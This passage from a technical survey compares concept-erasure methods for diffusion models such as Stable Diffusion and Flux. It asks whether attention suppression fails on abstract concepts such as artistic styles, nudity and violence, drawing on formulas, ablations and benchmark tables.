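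Removing the grouping hardly changed the results, but the modules took up four times the storage. Also removing the frozen matrix lowered recognition of the concepts to be kept from 72.50% to 67.81%, and removing the denoising term as well lowered it to 60.50%. Erasure became slightly stronger in the last two cases, so the frozen matrix and the denoising term protect the concepts to be kept but slightly weaken erasure. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the targets share no clear parent. For the nudity words, they used an empty prompt as the parent.

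### What a mask can do for a style

A macaw occupies part of a picture, but Van Gogh's style covers all of it, so an accurate mask for the style would be 1 everywhere. Then A ⊙ M equals A, and the masked loss reduces to Forget-Me-Not's. In the version by Tu and colleagues, 1 − M is 0 everywhere, so the denoising term vanishes, along with the protection it provided. If the segmentation tool instead finds nothing that matches the phrase, M is 0 everywhere and the attention loss gives no training signal. A mask that covers some object in the painting would be worse, since it would train the model on the wrong patches.

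Text-based protection should still work despite this problem. The frozen matrix would still protect "painting" while the model forgets one painter, and MACE's least-squares fits would still preserve how the model handles ordinary captions. This may be why MACE copes with styles. In a test that erased 100 artists, the average CLIP score between each prompt and its picture fell from 29.63 to 22.59 for the erased artists, but only from 28.90 to 28.58 for 100 artists meant to be kept. The mask is unlikely to explain that selectivity.

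Tu and colleagues left styles out of their tests. They found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably imitates only a few famous painters, such as Van Gogh and Monet, and that for most others the result depends heavily on the random starting noise. Testing whether a method erases an obscure painter's style may therefore measure the loss of an ability the model barely had.

### EraseAnything: suppression in joint attention

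*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapted attention suppression to Flux, which has no separate cross-attention layers for MACE's formulas to edit. *EraseAnything++* (Fan and colleagues, March 2026) extended the method to video. Both train small LoRA modules on the projections that compute the text tokens' queries and keys, and leave the text tokens' value projections unchanged.

The attention penalty is the sum of the weights in the target's columns of the joint attention matrix:

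L_attn = Σ (over target tokens k) Σ (over rows p) A[p, k]

Both words and image patches have rows in this matrix, so training also reduces how much other words attend to the target inside the model. The attention the target loses can shift to image patches or other words, whereas in cross-attention it could only shift to other text tokens.

The penalty no longer squares the attention weights, so its gradient shrinks less on patches that attend only weakly to the name. This should help with targets whose maps are diffuse. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). In the earlier example, where training lowered the weight on "Musk" from 0.366 to 0.028, this derivative falls from 0.232 to 0.027, about an eighth of its initial value. The derivative of the squared weight falls to about a hundredth.

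Fan and colleagues found that zeroing the target's columns is fragile on its own, because the concept can return when the wording of a prompt changes. They therefore pair the penalty with a version of ESD's negative guidance. Flux predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to move the noisy latent, where older models predict the noise. Training pushes the prediction for a prompt c that names the target towards

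v(∅) − 2 · (v(c) − v(∅))

which lies on the opposite side of the empty prompt's prediction from the target.

During training, the program also shuffles the words of each prompt so that the model learns to suppress a meaning rather than a position in the sequence. Fan and colleagues consider this harmless because Flux and its main text encoder, T5, tolerate changes in word order. That is plausible for "soccer" but less so for a relation between two things, where word order can determine who does what to whom.

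### Protecting other concepts in Flux

One preservation loss keeps the velocity predictions for unrelated concepts close to those of the original model. Another, the reverse self-contrastive loss, works on attention features. For a prompt such as "a nude girl", a language model suggests three unrelated replacements for "nude" and a dictionary tool supplies a synonym. The program runs one denoising step for each variant from the same starting noise and records the attention map of the changed word. Training then makes the target's map resemble those of the unrelated words and differ from the synonym's. (The formula as printed would do the reverse if minimised, so its sign is presumably a slip.)

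The synonyms help with erasure, and the unrelated words help with preservation. When Fan and colleagues removed the synonyms, the number of exposed body parts rose from 182 to 251. When they removed the unrelated words, the number was almost unchanged at 181, but general picture quality suffered. This design suits words that have good synonyms. *MACE* restricted most of its synonym tests to objects because synonyms for celebrities and artists are less precise, which also limits a loss that relies on synonyms when the target is a painter.

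Erasure and preservation often pull the weights in different directions. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later paper on erasure in models like Flux, the first EraseAnything alternates between the two objectives. EraseAnything++ instead sets a limit on how much harm each training step may do. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_p the gradient of the preservation loss. The update direction is

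d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_e · g_p − ε) / ‖g_p‖²)

A negative product g_e · g_p means that erasing would damage other concepts. If its magnitude is below the tolerance ε (0.05 by default, and unrelated to the noise ε), λ is zero and the erasure update is unchanged. For example, if the product is −0.25 and ‖g_p‖² is 1, λ is 0.2 and the product of g_p with the new direction is −0.05, the most harm the tolerance allows. Computing both gradients at every step would be slow, so the program instead adjusts λ according to whether the preservation loss has risen.

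Fan and colleagues compared this adaptive version with adding the two losses at a fixed weight, using 50 celebrities to erase and 50 to keep. With a low weight on preservation, the CLIP scores were 18.5 for the celebrities to erase and 22.5 for those to keep. With a high weight, the scores were 28.6 and 28.9, so almost nothing was erased. The adaptive version scored 20.1 and 28.2.

The same celebrity test casts some doubt on how much the attention penalty contributes. When each was combined with only the contrastive loss, negative guidance scored 21.5 and 27.1, while the attention penalty scored 23.1 and 26.5, which is worse on both measures. Fan and colleagues also report scores for the full method without negative guidance (21.8 and 27.9), but not without the attention penalty. Negative guidance may account for most of the erasure.

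For nudity, the detector found 605 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Flux, 199 after EraseAnything and 182 after EraseAnything++. UCE lowered the count to 173 but noticeably harmed ordinary pictures. Its FID, a statistical distance from real photographs where lower is better, was 30.71, compared with 21.67 for EraseAnything++ and 21.32 for the unedited model.

### Entities, abstractions and relationships

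Fan and colleagues also divided targets into entities such as soccer, abstractions such as artistic styles, and relationships such as a kiss, with ten concepts of each kind. Each cell in the table gives the score for the target, followed by the score for other concepts, so a good method has a low first score and a high second one.

| Method | Entities | Abstractions | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
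| Forget-Me-Not | 14.9 / 23.7 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 23.4 / 23.5 |
| *MACE* | 13.8 / 25.2 | 22.6 / 24.6 | 20.1 / 22.5 |
| EraseAnything | 12.5 / 26.7 | 20.8 / 25.7 | 18.4 / 25.2 |
| EraseAnything++ | 12.4 / 26.9 | 20.6 / 25.7 | 18.5 / 25.6 |

These numbers look like CLIP scores, which Fan and colleagues use for celebrities and styles, although the paper labels them as percentages of correct classifications. That label is very unlikely to be right, because it would mean the best method ruins nearly three quarters of the pictures it is supposed to preserve.

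All nine methods in the full comparison do worst on abstractions. Target scores range from 12.4 to 14.9 for entities, from 18.4 to 23.4 for relationships and from 20.4 to 26.1 for abstractions. The nine include ESD, UCE and concept ablation, which do not suppress attention maps, so the cause is not specific to attention suppression. The measure could explain part of the pattern, because CLIP may give higher scores to pictures of abstractions even before any editing, and the table has no row for the unedited model.

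Other figures still suggest that abstractions are hard to erase. After EraseAnything++, prompts with a synonym of an erased entity scored 18.6, well below the 26.9 for other concepts. For abstractions, the synonym score was 24.8, almost as high as the 25.7 for concepts that nobody had tried to erase. Stronger erasure did not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues tried five tolerances between 0 and 0.20, and the gap between the two scores stayed between 4.3 and 5.3 for abstractions, compared with 12.8 to 14.5 for entities.

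A separate test on 100 artists' styles is harder to interpret. EraseAnything++ scored 20.71 for erased artists and 27.32 for kept ones, a slightly wider gap than MACE's 22.59 and 28.58. But the scores for MACE and five other methods match, to two decimal places, those that the *MACE* paper reports for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test therefore seems to compare EraseAnything++ on Flux with those methods on a much older model, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it erases styles better.

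### Limiting how far the target moves

An attention penalty can always fall further, so it doesn't show when the target has moved far enough. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on this movement. The method acts on the target's keys and values instead of the attention weights, so it is closely related to attention suppression but not strictly a form of it. It needs an anchor concept, such as "person" for Barack Obama, but no reference images.

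Let e be the text vector of a target token, g that of the anchor, W₀ an original key or value projection and W the same projection during training. With "sim" for cosine similarity, the two main losses are

push = max(sim(We, W₀e) − m_push, 0)

pull = max(m_pull − sim(We, W₀g) / sim(W₀e, W₀g), 0)

The push loss moves the target's key or value away from its original direction and becomes zero once the similarity between them has dropped to m_push. The pull loss stays at zero as long as the target keeps at least a set share, m_pull, of its original similarity to the anchor. Chatthee and colleagues set this share at 40%. The average similarity to the anchor was 0.48 for 50 celebrities and 0.65 for 50 artistic styles, so the threshold is about 0.19 for an average celebrity and 0.26 for an average style. Using a single absolute threshold for all targets, which ignores this difference, gave worse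 results.

Two more losses keep the anchor's own keys and values in place and preserve the model's noise prediction for an empty prompt. The designs compare as follows:

| Method | What the erasure loss penalises | Where | What protects other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Squared attention to the target | Every patch | Nothing |
| *MACE* | Squared attention to the target | Patches inside an outline | Fits that preserve ordinary captions; training on late steps |
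| Tu and colleagues | Squared attention to a group of targets | Patches inside an outline | Denoising outside the outline; frozen LoRA matrix |
| Fan and colleagues | Attention to the target, plus negative guidance | Every row of joint attention | Unchanged predictions for unrelated concepts; contrastive loss; limit on harm per step |
| Chatthee and colleagues | Similarity to the target's old keys and values | Text projections | Pull towards an anchor; fixed anchor; unchanged empty-prompt prediction |

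Chatthee and colleagues tested 13 targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4: four celebrities, four painters, four characters or products, and nudity. They tested preservation on closely related concepts, such as 50 other artists when the target was a painter, and measured how much the edited model's pictures differed from the original's. Their method offered the best balance of erasure and preservation for celebrities, painters and characters. For nudity it roughly tied with DUO, a method that trains on preferences between pictures.

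The tests on Flux covered only Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. Detectors found the target in 1% of the method's pictures, compared with 33% for UCE and 0% for ESD, but ESD caused about six times as much drift in other pictures. A trial on Z-Image, a newer model, produced sample pictures but no measurements.

Concepts erased by this method can sometimes be recovered. After it erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a search for an artificial token that would restore nudity succeeded in 20% of cases. The rate was 69% for ESD and 79% for UCE, but only 4% for STEREO, which trains against such searches and damages other pictures far more.

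Chatthee and colleagues suppress attention to the end token as well as to the target's own tokens, which addresses a gap in Forget-Me-Not's default loss. In sample pictures, however, including the end token changed poses and backgrounds more than suppressing the target's own tokens alone, as one would expect if the end token also describes the rest of the scene.

The limit also depends on choosing a good anchor. Chatthee and colleagues call this choice subjective, since Obama could be replaced with a person, an African American or a US president. Their other anchors include "laptop" for a MacBook, "dressed person" for nudity and "a painting in the style of an artist" for Van Gogh. Each of these gives the model something definite to draw in place of the target. None of the 13 targets was an action, a relation or a political idea.

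## What makes a concept abstract, and how that defeats a token's map

Papers on concept erasure call artistic styles, brands and smiles "abstract", usually without defining the word. In their workshop paper, Zhang and colleagues define any concept as "an abstract idea representing an object of thought", a definition that also covers specific people such as Elon Musk. Tang and colleagues let raters of their heat maps reject a word as too abstract to judge, giving "the" as an example. In *HOSE* (2026), Wei, Li and colleagues call a cassette player an abstract concept because it overlaps with electronic devices in general. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) lists it among ordinary objects, along with a church and a parachute, and reports that existing methods already erase single objects of this kind almost perfectly.

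Overlap with similar concepts can make a concept harder to erase without making it abstract, as with zebras and horses. Three other properties matter more for attention suppression, which needs a token to suppress, patches that attend strongly to it, and reference pictures that resemble what the model will later draw.

A concept has a naming token if prompts that ask for it nearly always contain the same word or short name. "Elon Musk" counts even though it takes more than one token, because the program can find those tokens and treat them together. A concept has a bounded region if someone could outline it in a picture and leave none of it outside. It has a fixed look if a handful of reference pictures share the features people would recognise it by elsewhere. From here on, a concept is abstract if it lacks at least one of these properties.

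| Concept | Naming token | Bounded region | Fixed look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes, mainly the face | Yes |
| Van Gogh's style | Yes, the painter's name | No, it covers the whole picture | Largely: brushwork and colours recur |
| A smile | Partly: "happy" and "laughing" also produce one | Yes, the mouth and eyes | Yes |
| Nudity | No: many words name it and others imply it | Yes, the exposed body | Largely |
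| A kiss | Mostly: "kiss" or "kissing" | Roughly, two faces and the contact between them | Partly: people and poses vary |
| Violence | No: many words name it and others imply it | Sometimes, as with a wound | No |
| Communism | Partly: the word exists, but "hammer and sickle" evokes it too | Only where a symbol stands for it | No |

The entries are judgements about typical pictures, and some are debatable. Using the single label "abstract" for all these concepts causes confusion, because a method could fail on two of them for unrelated reasons. It could fail on Van Gogh's style, which has a name, because the style isn't confined to a region of the picture. It could fail on nudity, which does occupy a region, because no single name covers it.

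### The argument in five premises

The case that attention suppression fails on abstract concepts can be set out like this:

1. Attention suppression lowers attention to the tokens that name the target, and does little else.
2. In prompts that call for an abstract concept, other tokens carry much of it.
3. The attention map of an abstract concept is thin and wide, and a squared penalty has little effect on such a map.
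4. Reference pictures of an abstract concept have too little in common to stand for everything the model could draw of it.
5. The model's knowledge of an abstract concept lies in more places than its knowledge of an object, or in places that suppression does not change.

Therefore, suppression leaves abstract concepts largely in place.

The first premise follows from the design of the attention resteering loss. If it holds, any one of the other four would be enough to weaken the erasure. But the explanation must also show why the method is supposed to do well on concrete concepts and badly on abstract ones. A premise that is equally true of a concrete concept, such as Elon Musk, can't account for that difference, and some of the evidence below has this problem.

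Other researchers have made parts of the argument. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) observes that methods which suppress a word assume the concept is localised and lines up with that word. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) criticises a similar assumption, that a target appears as a stable pattern of activity which a method can suppress locally.

### When other tokens carry the concept

The text encoder mixes meaning between tokens, so the vector at each position depends on more than the word there. *TEA* (2026), which erases concepts by retraining the text encoder, tested how much this matters by restricting the erasure loss to the words that carried the target, marked by hand in every training prompt. The restricted version was worse at resisting adversarial prompts, which are written to bring an erased concept back. *TEA* attributes this to the positions left out of the loss, since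 the image network can still get the concept from them.

*TRCE* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt only implied nudity. The researchers set the attention maps of the end-token vectors to zero, a few at a time. The model drew a clothed man or woman when all of them were at zero, but the nudity returned if even one or two were left active.

By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues zeroed the attention to Elon Musk's name, the end token remained active and the model drew a stranger. So the end token can apparently supply "naked" but not one man's face. If so, the second premise separates the two kinds of target, because broad attributes survive in the rest of the prompt while the details of an identity depend on the name. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which does not pad with the end token, while the *TRCE* experiment needed a model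 with many end-token vectors.

Adding the end token to the loss would help erase nudity, but *STEDiff* reports that earlier studies found the padding vectors so entangled with one another that nobody could manipulate a single concept in them alone. Chatthee and colleagues consider leaving the end token out a promising refinement, but this probably suits erasing celebrities better than erasing nudity.

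The mixing seems less serious for concepts with a name. *Follow the Flow* reports that one or two of the tokens in a word or name are usually enough to convey its whole meaning. Similarly, *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) represents "Van Gogh" by copying the vector of the last token, "gogh", into every position after the start token. This works because the last token of a name in CLIP can draw on all the tokens before it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) finds traces of the surrounding words in the vector for "Church" in "An image of Church", but calls them weak and links them only to small deviations in the concepts it tries to preserve.

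Evidence on whether this also holds for styles and actions comes from Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They adapted causal tracing, a technique for finding which part of a network an output depends on. It compares three runs:

1. The clean run generates a picture from a caption in the normal way.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of the key word, such as "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer matches the caption.
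3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but copies the activity of a single layer from the clean run.

If the third picture matches the caption again, that layer carries enough information to produce the concept. Basu and colleagues measured the match with CLIP scores, using a threshold they set from human ratings.

The only such place they found in Stable Diffusion's text encoder was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the name. This held for objects, styles, colours and actions. They then edited that layer's output matrix with a least-squares fit, so that the name produced the same output as a neutral phrase. The edit took less than a second and removed both styles and objects, but editing any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not work.

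So targeting a concept through its name works as well for a style as for an object, at least in early versions of Stable Diffusion. It works less well in some later models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no single place of this kind in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, a model that uses the T5 text encoder. T5 lets every token draw on every other, so tokens after the name also contribute information about it. Edits that relied on the last token of the name did not work well on DeepFloyd. But this problem applies to erasing Snoopy as much as to erasing a style.

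All the captions in these tests named the concept, but the second premise is most convincing when the prompt doesn't name it. *TEA* points out that a whole sentence can define a concept without any specific token for it, which leaves no token to mark as the target. Han and colleagues give the example of violence, where UCE set up to suppress the concept for one prompt template may fail after a simple rephrasing, though they don't report a measurement. *Unlearn in Context* reports a milder form of the problem with named targets. ESD achieved an erasure score of 0.934 on prompts built around the keyword, but on prompts with richer contexts it did worse than a version trained on varied prompts.

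### Maps without edges

The third premise is about the shape of the attention map. The most useful evidence is still the 2022 study by Tang and colleagues, who examined maps from Stable Diffusion 2.0. To make one heat map per word, their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every layer's map to the same size before adding them up:

D_k[x, y] = Σ (over steps, layers and heads) A_k[x, y]

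Here A_k[x, y] is the enlarged attention weight of word k at position (x, y). DAAM turns the result into a region with an edge by keeping only the positions where D_k reaches a set fraction of its maximum. A threshold of 40% produced the regions that best matched hand-drawn outlines.

Tang and colleagues used human raters to evaluate the maps for words without an obvious outline. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and asked three people to rate each map from "bad" to "excellent". Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for adverbs and numerals were closer to "fair". But they dropped any word that at least one rater called too abstract, and only six parts of speech had enough ratings left. The ratings therefore suggest that the maps work reasonably well for words like "running" and "blue", but they don't cover the words that raters found hardest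 to connect to a picture.

They then compared the maps of grammatically related words, using 8,000 pairs from 1,000 captions:

| Pair | Share of the first word's map inside the second's | Share of the second word's map inside the first's |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its noun | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 76.4% | 63.9% |
| Object and its verb | 75.6% | 46.3% |

An adjective's attention map spreads well beyond its noun's map, although it would lie inside if the adjective stayed on the thing it describes. A verb's map also spreads beyond the maps of its subject and object, which is easier to explain because an action involves several participants and often their surroundings.

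To test whether the wide maps reflected a real effect on the image, Tang and colleagues fixed the layout of a scene and changed only the adjective. They started with a prompt for a rusty shovel in a clean shed. The map for "rusty" covered much of the image, and the shed did not look clean. When they replaced "rusty" with "metallic", the shed turned grey, and when they used "wooden", it turned to wood. The adjective was therefore affecting the background, consistent with its wide map.

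Related nouns blurred together as well. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that each named two things. For half the pictures, the two things came from the same category, such as a giraffe and a zebra. Both appeared in 52% of pictures when the pair was related, compared with 61% otherwise. The maps of related pairs overlapped by 46.7%, about twice as much as those of unrelated pairs (22.9%). Both things appeared in at most 36% of pictures when the overlap was high, and in more than 70% when it was low. This finding is about an old model and concrete nouns. Even though a giraffe has a name, a region and a fixed look, its map can still cover the zebra.

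A wide map is a problem for attention suppression because the loss squares each weight. Suppose a layer has 256 patches, and compare an object whose map is compact with a style whose map is flat. The numbers are invented so that the two words receive nearly the same total attention:

| | Object | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.4 on 20 patches, 0.02 on the other 236 | 0.05 on all 256 patches |
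| Total attention | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| Squared loss | 3.29 | 0.64 |
| Sum of derivatives, squared loss | 4.03 | 1.22 |
| Sum of derivatives, unsquared loss | 9.43 | 12.16 |

The squared loss for the object is 20 × 0.4² + 236 × 0.02² = 3.29, almost all from the 20 strong patches. The squared loss for the style is 256 × 0.05² = 0.64. The object's loss is about five times as large, even though the two words receive about the same total attention.

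Training depends on the derivative, 2a²(1 − a), which is 0.192 for a patch with a weight of 0.4 and 0.005 for a patch with a weight of 0.05, about a fortieth as much. But many more patches contribute for the style, and they all share one key for the token. If their queries point in similar directions, their contributions add up, and the total gradient on the style's key is about 30% of that on the object's. If the queries for sky, wheat and houses point in different directions, some of the contributions cancel out and the gradient is even smaller. EraseAnything's unsquared penalty removes this disadvantage and, in this example, produces a slightly larger gradient for the style than for the object.

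This illustration doesn't show that styles survive training. A weaker push can achieve the same result over more steps, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients, which would reduce the difference. A real style's map also need not be flat. In Zhang and colleagues' table, Van Gogh has the largest drop in Memorization Score, the opposite of what this argument would suggest.

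Stronger suppression has risks when a concept covers the whole picture. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) suppresses concepts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. The paper classes Van Gogh as a "global style" concept and advises against very strong suppression for such concepts.

The third premise therefore has good support for adjectives and some for verbs, and it is plausible for styles. It does not apply to smiles or nudity, which occupy regions of an image as definite as those of many objects.

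### Pictures with little in common

Attention suppression trains on reference pictures, which supply the queries that the name's key has to stop matching. A few photographs of Musk are enough to represent his face, but a few pictures of violence can show only some of its forms. If they show a fist fight, a bombed street and a bruised child, a model trained on them could still attend to "violence" while drawing an execution.

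The evidence for this fourth premise is indirect. The best comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments on terms with more than one meaning. After they trained the model to forget the Apple brand, the prompt "apple shape" brought out another meaning of the word. After they trained it to forget Daniel Craig, "James Bond" produced other actors. Each term behaved like a concept with several looks, and training on one look left others available. The researchers intended this, but it would be a failure for someone who wanted to erase James Bond altogether.

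Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that in most of the models they examined, the same few layers controlled a given type of attribute whatever the prompt. In DeepFloyd, the layers depended on the prompt. One set controlled the picture for "The British Monarch" and another set did for "The President of the United States". If one kind of knowledge can have different locations for different subjects, a concept that takes many forms might not have a single location either. But this pattern appeared in one model and for every kind of attribute, so it is weak evidence about abstract concepts in particular.

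A concept's varied look is less of an obstacle to methods that work on the text and need no pictures. In their 2023 study, Basu, Zhao and colleagues used their text-encoder edit to change who appears for "the President of the United States", a phrase whose correct picture changes after elections. The CLIP score for the outdated president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while that for the current one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Such an edit would presumably also work on the word "communism", however varied the pictures are, but it would not affect "a red flag with a hammer and sickle", which evokes the concept without naming it.

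### Where the knowledge sits

The fifth premise is that the model may store its knowledge of a zebra in the cross-attention layers, where suppression can affect it, and its knowledge of a style or an action elsewhere.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues tested the U-Net as they had the text encoder, restoring one of its 70 layers at a time. They covered objects, styles, colours and actions, but left out viewpoints and counting because the unedited model often got these wrong. Many layers could restore the picture, most of them in the part of the network that enlarges the image again. Much of the knowledge was in self-attention layers, where image patches exchange information, and in ResNet blocks, which process each patch together with its neighbours.

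Some layers mattered for only one type of attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style, but not an object, a colour or an action. This fits the premise that abstract concepts resist erasure, because attention suppression usually leaves self-attention layers alone. Actions contradict the premise, because the layer that mattered only for them was a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network. Actions are therefore the only one of the four types for which a cross-attention method has a specific layer to target, even though objects are supposed to be easier to erase.

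Causal tracing can also miss layers that are essential together. If 16 cross-attention layers each supply part of a concept, restoring any one of them will not bring the concept back. In 2024, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by removing information instead of restoring it. They gave most cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gave a few neighbouring layers a prompt with "a painting" in place of the artist's style. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it.

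In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough to control styles, and two others controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. Five people checked 132 pairs of pictures from several models and confirmed the change in 92.58% of their judgements. Switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers removed an artist's style, although switching off more also lowered the quality of the pictures. On this evidence, knowledge of a style is at least as concentrated as knowledge of an object, and it passes through layers that attention suppression trains.

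Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended this work to newer models, including Flux. To rank a model's blocks, they used a measure called attention contribution, which multiplies each attention weight by the value it lets through:

contribution of token j to patch i = ‖ Σ (over heads) A[i, j] · v_j · W_O ‖

Here v_j is the token's value and W_O is the matrix that passes the result to the rest of the network. A token with a large attention weight but a negligible value scores low, so the measure avoids the main weakness of plain attention maps. Zarei and colleagues then replaced the prompt in the highest-ranked blocks with a neutral one and checked whether the concept disappeared.

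Their results do not match the distinction between concrete and abstract concepts. In Flux, replacing the prompt in the top blocks removed celebrities, places and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals. The model's knowledge of animals therefore seems more diffuse, even though a panther, for example, has all three properties in the table above.

The number of blocks needed to remove a style varied widely. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough for about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso needed six to eight and Van Gogh about 12. Minimalist styles such as Patrick Caulfield's, which critics might call abstract, needed few blocks, while heavily textured ones such as Monet's needed many. This pattern is only a rough finding, because Zarei and colleagues got it by asking GPT-4o what the artists in each group had in common, then checking the answer against sample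 pictures. Van Gogh is one of the most common test cases in erasure research, so if his style is spread across unusually many blocks, tests on him could make styles in general look harder to erase than they are.

Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned only five of the 28 blocks to erase 30 artists' styles, using the training objective of concept ablation rather than attention suppression. This erased the styles about as strongly as tuning the whole model and preserved other content better.

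### Where to look, and what to draw

*Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts in the output-value circuit, the part of cross-attention that decides what a token adds to the picture. Attention suppression targets the other part, the query-key circuit, which produces the attention map.

For each attention head, they multiplied the value and output matrices together and split the product into components with singular value decomposition. Each component takes one direction in the space of text vectors, u_i, and turns it into one direction in the image features, with a strength of σ_i. They then compared a plain prompt, such as "a mountain", with the same prompt plus the concept, "a mountain in Van Gogh style". With c as the average text vector of each prompt, the relevance of a component is

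| σ_i · (c_concept · u_i − c_plain · u_i) |

A component scores high if the concept changes the prompt along that component's direction and the component is strong enough for the change to matter. Bae and colleagues ranked the components of all heads together and called the top few per cent the concept's signature.

When Bae and colleagues kept only a concept's signature and switched off everything else, the pictures differed greatly by kind of concept. Van Gogh and Picasso produced patterns without a scene, and "neon" produced glowing outlines. Nudity produced complete human figures in context, which suggests that it can't be separated from the body as neatly as brushwork can from a landscape. The team concludes that concepts occupy subspaces of different sizes. Still, removing the top 15 to 20% of components was enough to eliminate both styles and nudity, while removing more than 30% could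 damage the picture. The signatures of different concepts overlapped little, except for related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's.

They removed the top 20% of nudity components from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran prompts known to produce nudity. On one standard set, a detector found nudity in 4.24% of pictures, down from 25.03%. With ESD, the rate was 13.04%. On a set of adversarial prompts, the rate fell from 97.89% to 41.05%, and some other methods did better. *MACE*, which uses attention suppression, had no effect on the standard set (25.56%). This result conflicts with the large reduction in exposed body parts that the *MACE* paper reports, and the two tests may have used different versions of the edited model. It is therefore weak evidence that an attention loss cannot remove nudity.

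Attention suppression mostly leaves the output-value circuit unchanged, so the components that draw a concept remain available to any other token that points in the same direction. This applies to both Elon Musk and nudity, but many words point to nudity, while ordinary prompts rarely contain another token that points to Musk.

### Which concepts should resist

The fifth premise does not explain why abstract concepts would be harder to erase. Styles and actions can be located in the model, some of them in the cross-attention layers, while animals are more spread out than celebrities. The other three premises match the three properties in the table, and each applies to different targets.

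Van Gogh's style should resist erasure only because its map is wide. This is the weakest of the three obstacles, since longer training or an unsquared penalty could make up for it. A smile should be fairly easy to suppress when the prompt contains "smile", but it is likely to reappear when the prompt is "a delighted child". The problem of words is worst for nudity, because so many prompts imply it and the end token alone can bring it back.

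The word "kiss" gives the method a token to target, and causal tracing has located a cross-attention layer specific to actions. But that token's attention map probably covers both people and some of the background, so suppressing it may also change how the model draws two people standing close together.

Violence has no reliable name or fixed look, and often no distinct region in the image. Communism has a name, so suppression may well work on the prompt "a poster about communism". But pictures of communism consist of flags, statues, crowds and portraits, which have their own names, and lowering attention to "communism" doesn't change the attention to those names.

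## Artistic styles: what the measurements show

Researchers have measured erasure more thoroughly for artistic styles than for any other kind of abstract concept, so styles are the best test of whether abstract concepts resist attention suppression. The evidence so far is mixed. A style's wide attention map should make it hard to suppress, but Van Gogh had the largest drop in Memorization Score.

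### A benchmark made with photo filters

*UnlearnCanvas* tests styles and objects side by side. Its team collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches, and ran all 400 through 60 style filters from Fotor, an online photo editor. This produced 24,000 pictures, each with a known object and style. Some filters are named after painters or movements, such as "Van Gogh" and "Cubism", and others have names like "Cold Warm" and "Magic Cube".

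The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures for 20,000 steps, with captions such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". They also trained one classifier to recognise the styles and another to recognise the objects. The style classifier correctly identified 99.9% of held-out pictures and 98.8% of pictures that the fine-tuned model generated. *I-CARE* (2026) points out that recognition is nearly perfect before erasure, so the scores afterwards directly reflect what the erasure changed.

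Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts naming the target in which a classifier does not detect the target. Retain accuracy is the share of images generated from other prompts in which a classifier detects the concept named in the prompt. In-domain retain accuracy covers concepts of the same kind as the target, and cross-domain retain accuracy covers the other kind. When the target is a style, the first covers other styles and the second covers objects.

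The team erased 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, one at a time, with nine methods, including Forget-Me-Not, ESD, UCE and concept ablation. Of the other five, SEOT, by Li and colleagues, alters the prompt's text vectors. SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the target, so that the model draws a random replacement. SPM adds small adapters to the model, EraseDiff treats forgetting and retention as a two-level optimisation problem, and Scissorhands resets the weights most sensitive to the target and then repairs the model.

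| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.48% | 56.77% | 46.60% | 45.64% | 90.63% | 73.46% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |
| Concept ablation | 60.82% | 96.01% | 92.70% | 46.67% | 90.11% | 81.97% |
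| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| SEOT | 56.90% | 94.68% | 84.31% | 23.25% | 95.57% | 82.71% |
| SPM | 60.94% | 92.39% | 84.33% | 71.25% | 90.79% | 81.65% |
| EraseDiff | 92.42% | 73.91% | 98.93% | 86.67% | 94.03% | 48.48% |
| Scissorhands | 95.84% | 80.42% | 43.27% | 80.73% | 81.15% | 67.99% |

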